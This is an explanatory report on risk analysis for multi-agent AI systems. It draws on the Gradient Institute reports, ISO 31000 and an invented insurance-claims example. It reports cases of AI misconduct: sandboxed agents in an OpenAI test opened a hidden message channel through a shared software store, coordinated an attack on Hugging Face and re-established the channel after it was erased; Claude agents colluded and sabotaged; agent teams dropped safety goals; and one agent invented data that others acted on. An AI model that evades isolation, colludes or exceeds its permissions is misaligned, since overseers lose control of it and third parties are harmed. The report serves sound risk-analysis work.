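# Risk analysis for multi-agent AI systems: validity, staged testing and tools

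## Multi-agent systems and the steps of risk analysis

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that can affect one another's work. Some organisations build one on purpose to split up a long task. Others end up with one because several departments have each installed an agent and those agents now use the same files. Risk analysis for these systems means working out how the group could fail, how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, early enough to act on the answer.

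Two reports from Gradient Institute in Sydney set out a method for analysing the risks of multi-agent systems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers "governed" settings, in which one organisation configures and deploys every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to agents that interact across organisational boundaries. Both reports use terms from AI engineering and risk management, and the two fields sometimes use the same word with different meanings.

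### Agents and systems of agents

The agents are large language models (neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word) inside software that lets them act. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues divide that software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs a loop in which the model writes out what to do next, the harness turns that output into an action such as a database query or a file edit, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next round. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold is whatever else the model has to work with, such as tools, a memory or a connection to an outside service.

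The loop of planning, acting and observing is what makes the thing an agent. A program that puts every document through the same prompts in the same order also relies on a language model at each stage, but it is a workflow, since nothing in it chooses the next step. An agent can try another route when the first one fails. The price is that nobody can list in advance the steps it will take. ("Plan" is shorthand here. Reid and colleagues mean that the model produces text which, from a human, people would associate with planning, and they do not suggest that the underlying mechanism is the same.)

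Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they can affect each other's actions or information. The link between them may be a message, a structured call from one program to another, or a folder that both read and write. Two scheduling assistants that edit the same calendar are therefore a multi-agent system, even if they never exchange a message. The agents can also share the same design. Ten running copies of one agent count as ten agents because each works from its own context, meaning the text it is currently processing.

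A handoff is the point at which one agent passes work or information to another. The agent can pass it as free prose or as a form with fixed fields, such as policy number, date and amount. Missing information is easier to notice in a form, where it leaves a field empty, than in a fluent paragraph.

### Four typical arrangements

In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe four reference cases and sort them by which agents can communicate with each other, how the goals are divided, how often messages pass, what each agent can do, and whether it keeps a memory between jobs.

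The simplest system is a single agent that handles a whole task, such as booking a trip or sorting incoming email. It belongs in the list because every larger system inherits its weaknesses. For example, an agent that misreads instructions when it works alone will also misread them when it works with other agents.

In a system with an orchestrator and specialised delegates, the orchestrator receives the whole task, divides it, assigns the parts to the delegates and combines their outputs. A research pipeline might have one delegate search the literature, another write code and a third check the results. The delegates generally do not see the full task, so they would have difficulty noticing if the orchestrator divided it badly.

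A collaborating swarm has no hub. The agents share one goal, communicate often and in all directions, and decide together how to divide the work and combine the results. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents exploring a threat from geopolitical, technical and legal angles. The hope is that agents with different perspectives will correct each other's mistakes, though frequent communication can also spread them.

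A distributed task force consists of agents with separate, lasting jobs. A company might have HR, finance and IT support agents, each serving its own department and contacting the others when a matter involves them. These agents run continuously and keep their memories. They may have to discover one another, since none starts with complete information about the network. Their goals fit their departments but may not fit the organisation as a whole, which matters when they draw on the same budget or stock.

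Real systems combine these types. A coding agent in an IT department may act as an orchestrator, starting temporary workers for parts of a job, while also belonging to a wider task force.

An invented case, the claims system, gives these terms something to hold on to. An insurer runs four agents. The intake agent reads each claim as it arrives, with its forms, photographs and repair invoices, and extracts the facts. The assessment agent decides whether the policy covers the loss and how much is due. The fraud agent compares the claim with earlier ones and looks for signs of deception, and the payment agent sends the money. The order is fixed, as in a workflow, but each stage is an agent that chooses its own steps: the fraud agent, say, decides which past claims to look up and when it has seen enough. All four write to a shared claim file, and the insurer configures every one of them, so the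 setting is governed. (It stays governed only as long as claimants file for themselves. A claimant's own AI agent would bring in a party the insurer does not control.)

### What could happen, and what to do about it

Reid and colleagues take their risk management steps from ISO 31000, the risk management guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization. ISO (2018) wrote them for organisations of any size and sector, so they contain nothing specific to AI. They are guidance, and ISO notes that they cannot be used for certification. A third edition is in preparation, but the 2018 text is still current.

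Four of the steps matter most here. ISO groups identification, analysis and evaluation together as "risk assessment", and treatment follows.

| Step | Question | In the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What could happen? | The intake agent misreads an amount and the other agents accept it |
| Analysis | How likely is it, and what would follow? | How many claims in a thousand go wrong this way, and what each one costs |
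| Evaluation | Is the risk acceptable, or does it need treatment? | The insurer compares that loss with the limit it set beforehand |
| Treatment | What will the organisation do about it? | A person must approve any payment above a set sum |

The limit in the third row should come from the organisation's risk criteria. ISO advises organisations to set these criteria at the start, including how much risk they are willing to take, and to revise them when necessary. Without them, an analyst can report a precise error rate and nobody will know whether it is acceptable. An organisation can treat a risk by adding safeguards that make the event less likely or less damaging, but it may also drop the activity, remove the source of the risk, share the loss through insurance or a contract, or knowingly keep the risk as it is. Although the steps are listed in sequence, ISO describes the process as iterative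 in practice, since a treatment can fail or create a new risk that the organisation must then identify.

A failure mode is a specific way the system can fail. A risk factor is a condition of the deployment that makes a failure more likely but is not itself a failure. A risk is a failure mode together with its likelihood and the severity of its consequences.

The four agents in the claims system might all run on the same underlying model, which is a risk factor. Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation can have a risk factor and still deploy successfully. A failure mode would be the intake agent reading $1,200 on a blurred invoice as $12,000 and the later agents missing the error because they share its weaknesses. If testing suggests that this happens in two claims out of a thousand, and each case overpays by $10,800, the insurer can estimate the risk as an expected loss of $21,600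 per thousand claims. Having a person check every payment above $5,000 would reduce the risk because it should prevent most of the overpayment, even though the agents would misread invoices just as often.

This calculation is easy because the harm is an amount of money and the failure is fairly common. It is harder to put a monetary value on a wrongly refused claim. For rare events with severe consequences, ISO acknowledges that risk can be difficult to quantify and recommends a combination of techniques. ISO also defines risk more broadly than the definition above, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes positive effects, while the Gradient reports deal with negative ones.

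"Evaluation" causes more confusion than any of these. In risk management it means deciding whether a risk is acceptable, as in the third row of the table. In AI it usually means testing what a model or system can do, often against a benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks. Reid and colleagues flag the clash in the 2025 report. An engineer who says the evaluation is finished may mean only that the tests have run, while a risk manager takes this to mean that somebody has accepted the risk. The 2026 report does not quite remove the ambiguity, since Reid and colleagues there define evaluation as establishing whether a system is fit for purpose, which is somewhere between a measurement and a decision. Using "risk evaluation" for the decision and "testing" for the measurement is safer.

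### What the two reports cover

The Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned both reports. The first appeared on 29 July 2025. The department released the second on 10 August 2026 as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication.

The 2025 report provides tools for risk identification and part of risk analysis. Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes of governed systems and ways to estimate how likely each one is. They leave severity, acceptability and treatment to the organisation because these depend on the particular use and on how much risk the organisation is willing to bear. This is reasonable, but ISO counts consequences as part of analysis, so someone who applies only the 2025 techniques will estimate the likelihood of each failure without assessing its consequences. The report has a short list of questions about consequences,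 which the insurer has to answer: how widely the harm could spread, how quickly it would develop, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it would set off further failures.

Two more limits come from choices of scope. Reid and colleagues focus on interactions between agents and set aside most interactions between agents and their human supervisors. They also prioritise unreliability over deception, because in mid-2025 they judged that most organisational risk came from agents that were not capable enough. That emphasis looks narrower now that Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) has reported experiments in which groups of Claude agents colluded and committed sabotage, as well as failing to coordinate.

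The 2026 report focuses more on controls. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers. In the first, which is the setting of the 2025 report, one organisation governs every agent; in the second, several organisations share a set of rules; in the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. For each tier they list risk factors, failure modes and possible controls, and identify who could apply those controls. They again leave the choice of controls to the organisation, because a control that makes sense for a bank's payments may be a waste of money for a meeting scheduler.

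### Who runs such systems in 2026

It is not yet clear how many organisations need multi-agent risk analysis, despite the amount of talk about agents. For their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and companies that supply agents. They found many agents but few deliberate connections between them. As of mid-2026, they had not yet seen an organisation intentionally connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols.

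Instead, they found two groups of agents. Inside organisations, agents help staff write code, do research or arrange meetings, and a person or a program can check the output. These agents may interact through shared documents and calendars, and coding agents start their own workers to handle parts of a job in parallel. Customer-facing agents have much tighter limits. A router may pass a query to a specialist, but it typically hands over the whole conversation once, and often only one agent is active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. These findings come from a modest sample at one point in time (the acknowledgements for industry consultation list ten people), so they are better evidence of what is typical than of whether rarer systems exist.

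*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures show that agents are spreading, but not whether they are connected. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, reported that companies such as Adobe and Salesforce were getting better returns from fewer, more targeted deployments. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), it found that 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the figure has probably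 changed.

AI laboratories describe very different systems. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search of DNA data by Claude agents with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) describes a project with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research, in which thousands of agents worked in parallel on data from millions of brain cells. The number of agents is a poor guide to how closely they depend on each other. A thousand agents that each analyse a slice of a dataset and report back may have fewer consequential links than the four agents in the claims system.

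Cost may explain part of the gap. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) summarises an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that the main benefit of a swarm is speed. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a single agent to reach the same performance, but because the four run in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. Returns also diminish, as ten times as many agents achieved only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. A laboratory that is in a hurry and has its own computers can accept using more tokens to finish sooner. An insurer with a steady flow of claims has less reason to, and about a fifth of the respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues said that operating costs already constrained their use of AI.

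After experimenting with swarms of its own agents, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that true multi-agent systems were "still in their infancy". Its researchers found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a well-defined request and return a well-defined result. An orchestrator and its delegates come close to that. The agents stumbled when they had to work as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, roughly as in a distributed task force. This is also the arrangement an organisation is most likely to reach without planning to, as one department after another adds an agent.

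## Why the whole system has to be analysed

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues warn against relying on separate tests of each agent: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". An organisation that acquires its agents one department at a time will probably test them that way too. Each department checks that its own agent does its job, but nobody tests the agents together.

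This means only that test results for the parts are not enough to show whether the whole system is safe. Groups of agents could still be safe most of the time, and even safer than a single agent doing the same work.

### From parts to whole

The argument has four premises.

Errors pass between agents. A test of the assessment agent in the claims system would normally give it a correctly extracted claim. In live use it gets whatever the intake agent wrote, and if the intake agent misread an invoice, the assessment agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still approve the wrong amount. An agent's test score therefore applies to the kind of input used in the test, and in a multi-agent system the input comes from other agents. Later agents may also correct few of the errors they receive. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic in which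 the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Agents' behaviour depends on the history of their interactions. Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A test that starts every agent afresh would probably miss this failure, because it depends on a particular sequence of events. The number of possible sequences also grows very quickly as agents are added.

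No agent is given the whole task. The payment agent has an amount and an account number, but may have no information about how thoroughly the fraud agent searched the earlier claims. A requirement on the whole process, such as never paying for the same damage twice, may not be in any agent's instructions.

Some outcomes have no single faulty step, which Reid and colleagues call "diffuse causation". Suppose the assessment agent approves borderline claims because the fraud agent will check them next, while the fraud agent takes approval as a sign that a claim is sound. Together, these policies let borderline claims through without a serious check. Each policy is defensible on its own, so someone searching the logs for the agent at fault would not find one.

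Some of these premises support system testing more strongly than others. An analyst could address much of the first by testing each agent separately on bad inputs as well as good ones. The others are harder to address this way because the relevant conditions may arise only when the agents run together.

### Four agents at 95%

The simplest case needs only the first premise. Suppose the insurer tests each of its four agents alone, on the same set of claims and with correct inputs, and each handles 95% of them correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that no agent corrects another. A claim then comes out right only if all four agents get it right:

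0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.8145

About 19 in every 100 claims go wrong, although no agent has an error rate above 5%. With ten agents that each have a 5% error rate, about 40 would go wrong. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) explains that this happens because agents working on different subtasks provide no redundancy, so the whole task succeeds only if every subtask does.

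Real errors are rarely independent. Agents that run on the same model may all misread the same blurred invoices. In a chain, this raises the share of claims handled correctly, because the errors fall on fewer claims. As long as nobody corrects any errors and the handoffs add none, that share must lie between 80%, if no two agents ever fail on the same claim, and 95%, if all four fail on exactly the same claims.

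These limits help the insurer interpret a test of the whole system. If the system gets only 70% of claims right, no pattern of overlap between the agents' errors can explain the result. Either the handoffs are adding failures, or the component tests used easier inputs than the agents get in practice. A result above 95% would mean some agents are correcting others.

The sum leaves out correction, so it can be too pessimistic. For example, the payment agent might flag $12,000 as implausible for a dented bumper. The sum also ignores the size of errors, which can shrink or grow as they pass from one agent to the next. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), a study of chains of two to seven agents, therefore measures attenuation as well as amplification.

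### Why a team can be less careful than one agent

Competence is only part of safety. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software team. The teams did better on the business goals but followed the ethical standards in the models' behaviour specifications less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why this happened and what would help.

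In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The instructions set a safety goal, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and a business goal, to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide where to compromise. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal requires treating at least 27 patients. Treating 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

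Srinivasan and colleagues gave this task either to one coding agent or to a team in which a manager agent split the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent. All nine agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, running each about 30 times in each set-up.

The gap between the teams and the single agent on one task did not predict the gap on the other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But the gap did not consistently grow with capability. On the second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points against 12 to 17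 for the other models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams mostly kept to their own modules. They were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on patient data, to discover that it was missing sepsis cases, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across the five models, single agents led by an average of 24 points, which fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for these three behaviours.

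That percentage should be read with some caution. A Claude model labelled the behaviours from the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels, although its instructions were to quote evidence for every label and not to reason backwards from the outcome. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The better evidence comes from changing who was responsible for safety. In some teams the manager appointed one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and also wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. Together, these changes returned the sepsis teams to the range of the single agents. On the recommender, they narrowed the gap to a few points for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The safety lead alone worked less consistently, and the specification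 alone helped only modestly on the sepsis task. Group chat did not reliably help, and neither did review, even when reviewers were prompted to look for safety problems in the whole system.

All the models came from one developer, and the tasks forced a choice between safety and money, so a lower safety score partly reflects a different compromise rather than a worse program. The size of the gap will not carry over to an insurer, but the concern still applies. An instruction to pay valid claims promptly and keep costs down contains a similar conflict, and no agent in the claims system as described is responsible for getting the whole claim right.

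### How the arrangement changes the errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured task success, not safety. The study tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with the same overall budget for teams and single agents. The teams took four forms: independent agents whose outputs the system simply joined, an orchestrator with delegates, peers that debated, and a hybrid of the last two.

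On average the teams did only 0.3% worse than the single agents, but the results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, an orchestrator with delegates raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, independent agents lowered the rate from 57% to 17%. The financial questions could be divided, so separate agents could look at regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time. The steps of the Minecraft task had to be done in order. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object in three turns, while a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

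Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These "trace-level" factors estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, but the share of tasks the teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The amplification factor also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers controlled for other features of coordination. Extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, but the study's models date from 2025 or earlier, so this and other specific thresholds have probably moved.

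The arrangement of agents can also reduce errors predictably. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) models agents that each add a small random deviation at every step. If *k* agents perform the same step and the system averages their answers, the variance of the deviation falls from σ² to σ²/*k*, so the typical error shrinks by a factor of √*k*. Averaging four agents should therefore halve the accumulated error compared with a chain, and the experiments came close to that. The insurer cannot use this result directly, because its four agents each do a different job.

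Systems with similar pass rates may fail in different ways. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) found similar pass rates for one-agent and two-agent systems in 15 tests of automated microscopy. The two-agent systems more often exceeded limits on time or tool calls, whereas the single agents more often completed the task without following the steps that the benchmark expected. An organisation that looked only at pass rates could choose safeguards for the wrong kind of failure.

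### Voting, review and simple pipelines

Reid and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that several agents can correct individual errors by voting. If the insurer ran three copies of each agent and took the majority answer at every stage, each stage would be right 99.3% of the time and the whole chain 97%, assuming the copies' errors were independent. This would take about three times as much computing. In practice the copies would share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

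Debate among agents seems to help less than a majority vote over separate runs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed results for 14 model-benchmark pairings. On average, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five runs with no communication between them 74.7%. Across nine published studies, multi-agent systems scored on average 4.2 points below single-agent baselines that had repeated attempts or a matched budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also found that one agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs with the same reasoning budget, unless the agent's use of its context was badly degraded.

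Discussion can even make accurate agents less accurate. Suppose that one round corrects a wrong agent 30% of the time, but makes a right agent switch to a wrong answer 5% of the time. If 95% of the agents start out right, accuracy gains 1.5 points and loses 4.75, falling to about 92%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives that, if the correction rate *a* and the corruption rate *b* stay constant, discussion lowers accuracy whenever initial accuracy is above *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 86% here. The case for communication is stronger when agents hold different evidence, as they do in the claims system, because a message can then contain information the receiver lacks.

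So voting and review can improve a system, but testing each component separately is still not enough. Whether a reviewer catches the intake agent's errors depends on which errors that agent makes, so the insurer can only find out if the reviewer catches them by testing the two together.

A more serious objection is that simple pipelines may not need this much analysis. For a customer-facing router that passes each full conversation to a specialist, thorough component tests and a modest number of end-to-end runs may be enough, and an elaborate simulation would probably waste money. Some end-to-end runs are still necessary because the 95% calculation also applies to fixed pipelines, and because someone has to check that the full context actually reaches the specialist. The claims system is not this simple, because later agents work from what earlier ones wrote in the claim file.

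*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) suggests a middle way between testing components separately and testing the whole system. Its model takes measurements of how each agent responds to erroneous input, combines them along the route the work actually took, and predicts how susceptible the whole system is to spreading errors. If such predictions hold up beyond the ten knowledge and reasoning settings in the accompanying benchmark, analysts could go back to testing components for much of their work. They would have to give those components wrong inputs on purpose and have an accurate map of which agents can influence which others.

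### When the map is wrong

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with a large number of agents. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a realistic test environment meant to be cut off from real systems, and was supposed to be isolated from the other agents. By design, this was not a multi-agent system. But the agents could install software from a shared internal store that did not keep its users' activity separate, and some found that they could leave messages there.

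Two staff members from the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Together the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

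Even a careful analysis of any one of these agents would have been too narrow, because the agents were linked. The link ran through a software tool, so a diagram of agents and authorised messages would not have shown it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know this was significant. Their staff rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the messages, and the agents soon found another way to post them.

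The counts are approximate because METR had no record of a small part of the communication, and its investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The setting was also unusual, with very persistent models, reduced safeguards and some tasks that turned out to be impossible. An insurer's agents would have less reason to look for hidden channels. But the agents in the AI Village misled one another through an ordinary shared folder.

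### Drawing the boundary

The system boundary separates what an analysis covers from what it treats as surroundings. The safest way to draw it is to start with the agents and add everything that could connect them.

| List | What to record | In the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Every running copy, and any workers an agent can start | The four agents, plus extra copies of the intake agent on busy days |
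| Links | Messages and calls, their direction, and whether the receiver gets the original material or a summary | The assessment agent gets extracted facts and perhaps not the photographs |
| Shared files and data | Everything that two agents can reach, including memories and logs | The claim file and the records of earlier claims |
| Tools | The service behind each tool, who else uses it, and whether it keeps users apart | The payment service and the document reader |
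| People | Who can approve, correct or stop an action, and what information they have | The person who checks payments above $5,000 |
| Outside agents | Agents of customers or suppliers that can send something in | A claimant's assistant or a repair shop's invoicing agent |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends recording, for the links, whether a later agent can request new evidence from an earlier stage and where contradictory results are brought together. If the fraud agent and the assessment agent disagree, for example, the insurer should know which agent or person will find out.

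The analyst next checks, for each pair of agents, whether one could change what the other does or knows by any route on the list. If it could, both belong inside the boundary, along with whatever connects them. Tools and people that stand between an agent and a consequential action, such as a payment, also belong there. An outside agent belongs in the analysis even though the insurer cannot configure it. The company that supplies the language model is a different case, because Reid and colleagues treat it and the organisation as jointly deploying one agent.

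Leaving anything outside the boundary relies on an assumption, which the analyst should write down with a way to check it. For example, the insurer might assume that copies of the intake agent cannot read each other's working files. It can test this by placing a harmless marker in one copy's files and trying to find it from another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says, "Topology should be tested through faults, not inferred from diagrams," where topology means the pattern of connections. The insurer could do this by inserting a known error into a test claim and tracking where it turns up. Such tests only cover routes that somebody has thought of, so the insurer should also monitor its shared services for traffic that no agent's job explains.

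The insurer needs to revise the list whenever it adds an agent, gives one a new permission or changes a model. Reid and colleagues say that any agent needs re-testing after a software update. An update can also lead an agent to use a route it previously ignored. If the list becomes too long to analyse, removing connections is better than leaving them out of the analysis. For instance, giving each copy of the intake agent its own folder may be easier than working out everything that could go wrong in a shared one.

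## Finding the ways a system can fail

Once the insurer knows what belongs to its system, it needs a list of the ways that system could fail. Any failure missing from the list will also be missing from the tests. An analyst can start from types of failure that researchers have described, records of systems that went wrong, or outcomes the organisation cannot accept. Each starting point tends to turn up failures that the others miss.

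### Starting from known types

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes for systems run by one organisation:

- In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes an unexpected mistake and later agents build on it.
- In a communication failure, agents lose, misread or leave out information as they pass it on.
- In monoculture collapse, agents that run on the same or similar models fail together on the same input.
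- In conformity bias, agents adopt and reinforce one another's views instead of checking them.
- In deficient theory of mind, an agent works from wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do.
- In mixed motive dynamics, each agent sensibly pursues its own goal and the organisation gets a worse result.

They also rate how exposed each of the four typical arrangements is to each mode.

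| Failure mode | Single agent | Orchestrator and delegates | Swarm | Distributed task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | High | High | High | High |
| Communication failures | – | High | High | High |
| Monoculture collapse | – | High | High | High |
| Conformity bias | – | Some | High | High |
| Deficient theory of mind | – | Some | High | High |
| Mixed motive dynamics | – | Some | Some | High |

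The ratings are a guide to where to look first, not measured frequencies. The claims system does not match any column exactly. Its agents have little to discuss, as with an orchestrator and its delegates, but they have separate, lasting jobs, as in a task force. When two columns fit, the insurer should probably use the higher rating.

A ready-made list is quick to apply and can alert an analyst to problems that have not happened yet. But these six modes overlap. When later agents accept the misread $1,200 invoice because they share the intake agent's model, the result is a cascading failure and arguably also monoculture collapse. Two analysts could classify it differently, so their counts would not be comparable.

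### From a list to a chain of causes

In 2026, Reid and colleagues reorganized the list as a chain. A risk factor produces a failure mode through some mechanism, and the failure mode has consequences if nobody contains it.

For example, the risk factor might be that the assessment agent and the fraud agent run on the same model. The mechanism is that both mistake a certain style of forged repair invoice for a genuine one. They therefore agree that the claim is sound, a failure mode that Reid and colleagues call false consensus. The consequence is that the insurer pays for a repair that never happened.

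Breaking the failure up like this helps the insurer decide where to add controls. Running the fraud agent on a different model would be a prevention control, because it acts before the failure. A waiting period in which staff can recall a payment would limit the damage afterwards, which makes it a recovery control. The chains also branch, so one cause, such as free-text handoffs, can contribute to communication failures, cascading failures and leaks of private information.

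Only two of the original six modes kept their place as failure modes.

| Mode in 2025 | Place in the 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Still a failure mode |
| Communication failures | Still a failure mode |
| Monoculture collapse | A risk factor for false consensus and cascading failures |
| Conformity bias | A risk factor for false consensus and cascading failures |
| Deficient theory of mind | Part of the explanation of communication failures |
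| Mixed motive dynamics | A risk factor where agents serve different organisations |

The last row could mislead a company that runs all its own agents. Its finance agent and its stock-control agent can work against each other, but mixed motives do not appear among the risk factors for a single organisation. Reid and colleagues partly deal with this by allowing "organisation" to mean a division or even a team. A company whose departments configure their own agents should therefore read both parts of the report.

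The 2026 report lists ten risk factors and thirteen failure modes for systems under one organisation. Several of the new failure modes concern interactions between agents. In shared-understanding drift, agents gradually come to rely on a fact or meaning that does not match reality, as happened with the invented contact list in the AI Village. In context leakage, information from one person's case reaches someone who should not see it. A "confused deputy" is an agent that uses its permissions on behalf of another agent that lacks them. For example, the intake agent cannot send money, but it might write "approved, pay today" in the claim file, and the payment agent might then send the payment. An agent can also start helpers that keep running after it has stopped.

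The remaining additions are failures of the people and procedures around the agents. Staff may be unable to tell which agent caused an outcome, or who is accountable for that agent. Reviewers may receive more decisions than they can examine, or be unable to reconstruct a decision from logs scattered across several agents. Tests may miss failures because they cover each agent separately, or because the AI judge makes the same errors as the agents it judges. All of these can happen without an agent making a mistake, so an insurer that looked only for agents' mistakes might never test the person who approves payments above $5,000.

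### Information that reaches the wrong reader

Reid and colleagues trace context leakage to two risk factors. Developers train most models to talk to one user at a time, so the models get little practice tracking who is allowed to know what. Free-text handoffs between agents also make it easy to pass on confidential details.

Their best-known evidence comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which used 20 meeting transcripts written with the help of GPT-4. In each one, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make clear that the colleague must not find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins the meeting. A model was told to respect privacy and had to write a summary for all the attendees.

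GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%. In ten attempts per transcript, GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once for 80% of transcripts and ChatGPT for 85%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. InstructGPT, an older model, leaked the secret in only 9% of its summaries, but it left out the information that everyone needed in 64% of them. A leakage test should therefore also check that the necessary information gets through, because an agent can avoid most leaks by passing on almost nothing.

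Mireshghallah and colleagues tested these 2023 models one at a time, so the percentages are a poor estimate of leakage in a current multi-agent system. The experiment is better evidence that leakage can happen without any attack or misunderstanding between agents. In the claims system, information would leak if the fraud agent's notes about a witness ended up in a letter to the repair shop.

### Starting from recorded failures

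An analyst can also collect logs of systems that failed and classify what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the best-known list of such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They began with 150 traces (complete logs of a run) from five open-source systems that worked on programming and mathematics problems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each.

Six experts read the traces without a prepared list of failures. They labelled whatever they saw going wrong, compared the labels across systems, and continued until further traces added nothing new. This took each expert more than 20 hours. Three annotators then independently applied the resulting draft list to five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the final rounds, their agreement averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and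 1 is perfect agreement.

The finished list has 14 failure modes in three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44% | Repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements, not noticing that the task is done |
| Misalignment between agents | About a third | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, acting against the agent's own stated reasoning |
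| Task verification | About a quarter | Stopping too early, checking the result badly or not at all |

The shares come from a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven systems, which OpenAI's o1 model labelled. Its labels matched the experts' with an agreement score of 0.77. The model chose from a finished list of 14 modes, so the larger set is better evidence of how common those modes are than of whether others exist. The shares have also changed between versions of the study. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes figures from an earlier version, with just over 200 traces, in which misalignment between agents accounted for 37% of failures.

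Recorded failures are often specific enough to suggest a repair. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive agent the final say, which contributed to a 9.4% increase in the task success rate.

The list's main weakness is that it depends on which systems' failures somebody recorded. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that theirs is exhaustive. They counted a run as a failure only if it missed its objective, which excludes errors that did not affect the result. *MASIF* (2026) also looks for such errors in successful runs. An insurer should care about them because an error that did no harm on one claim may be expensive on the next.

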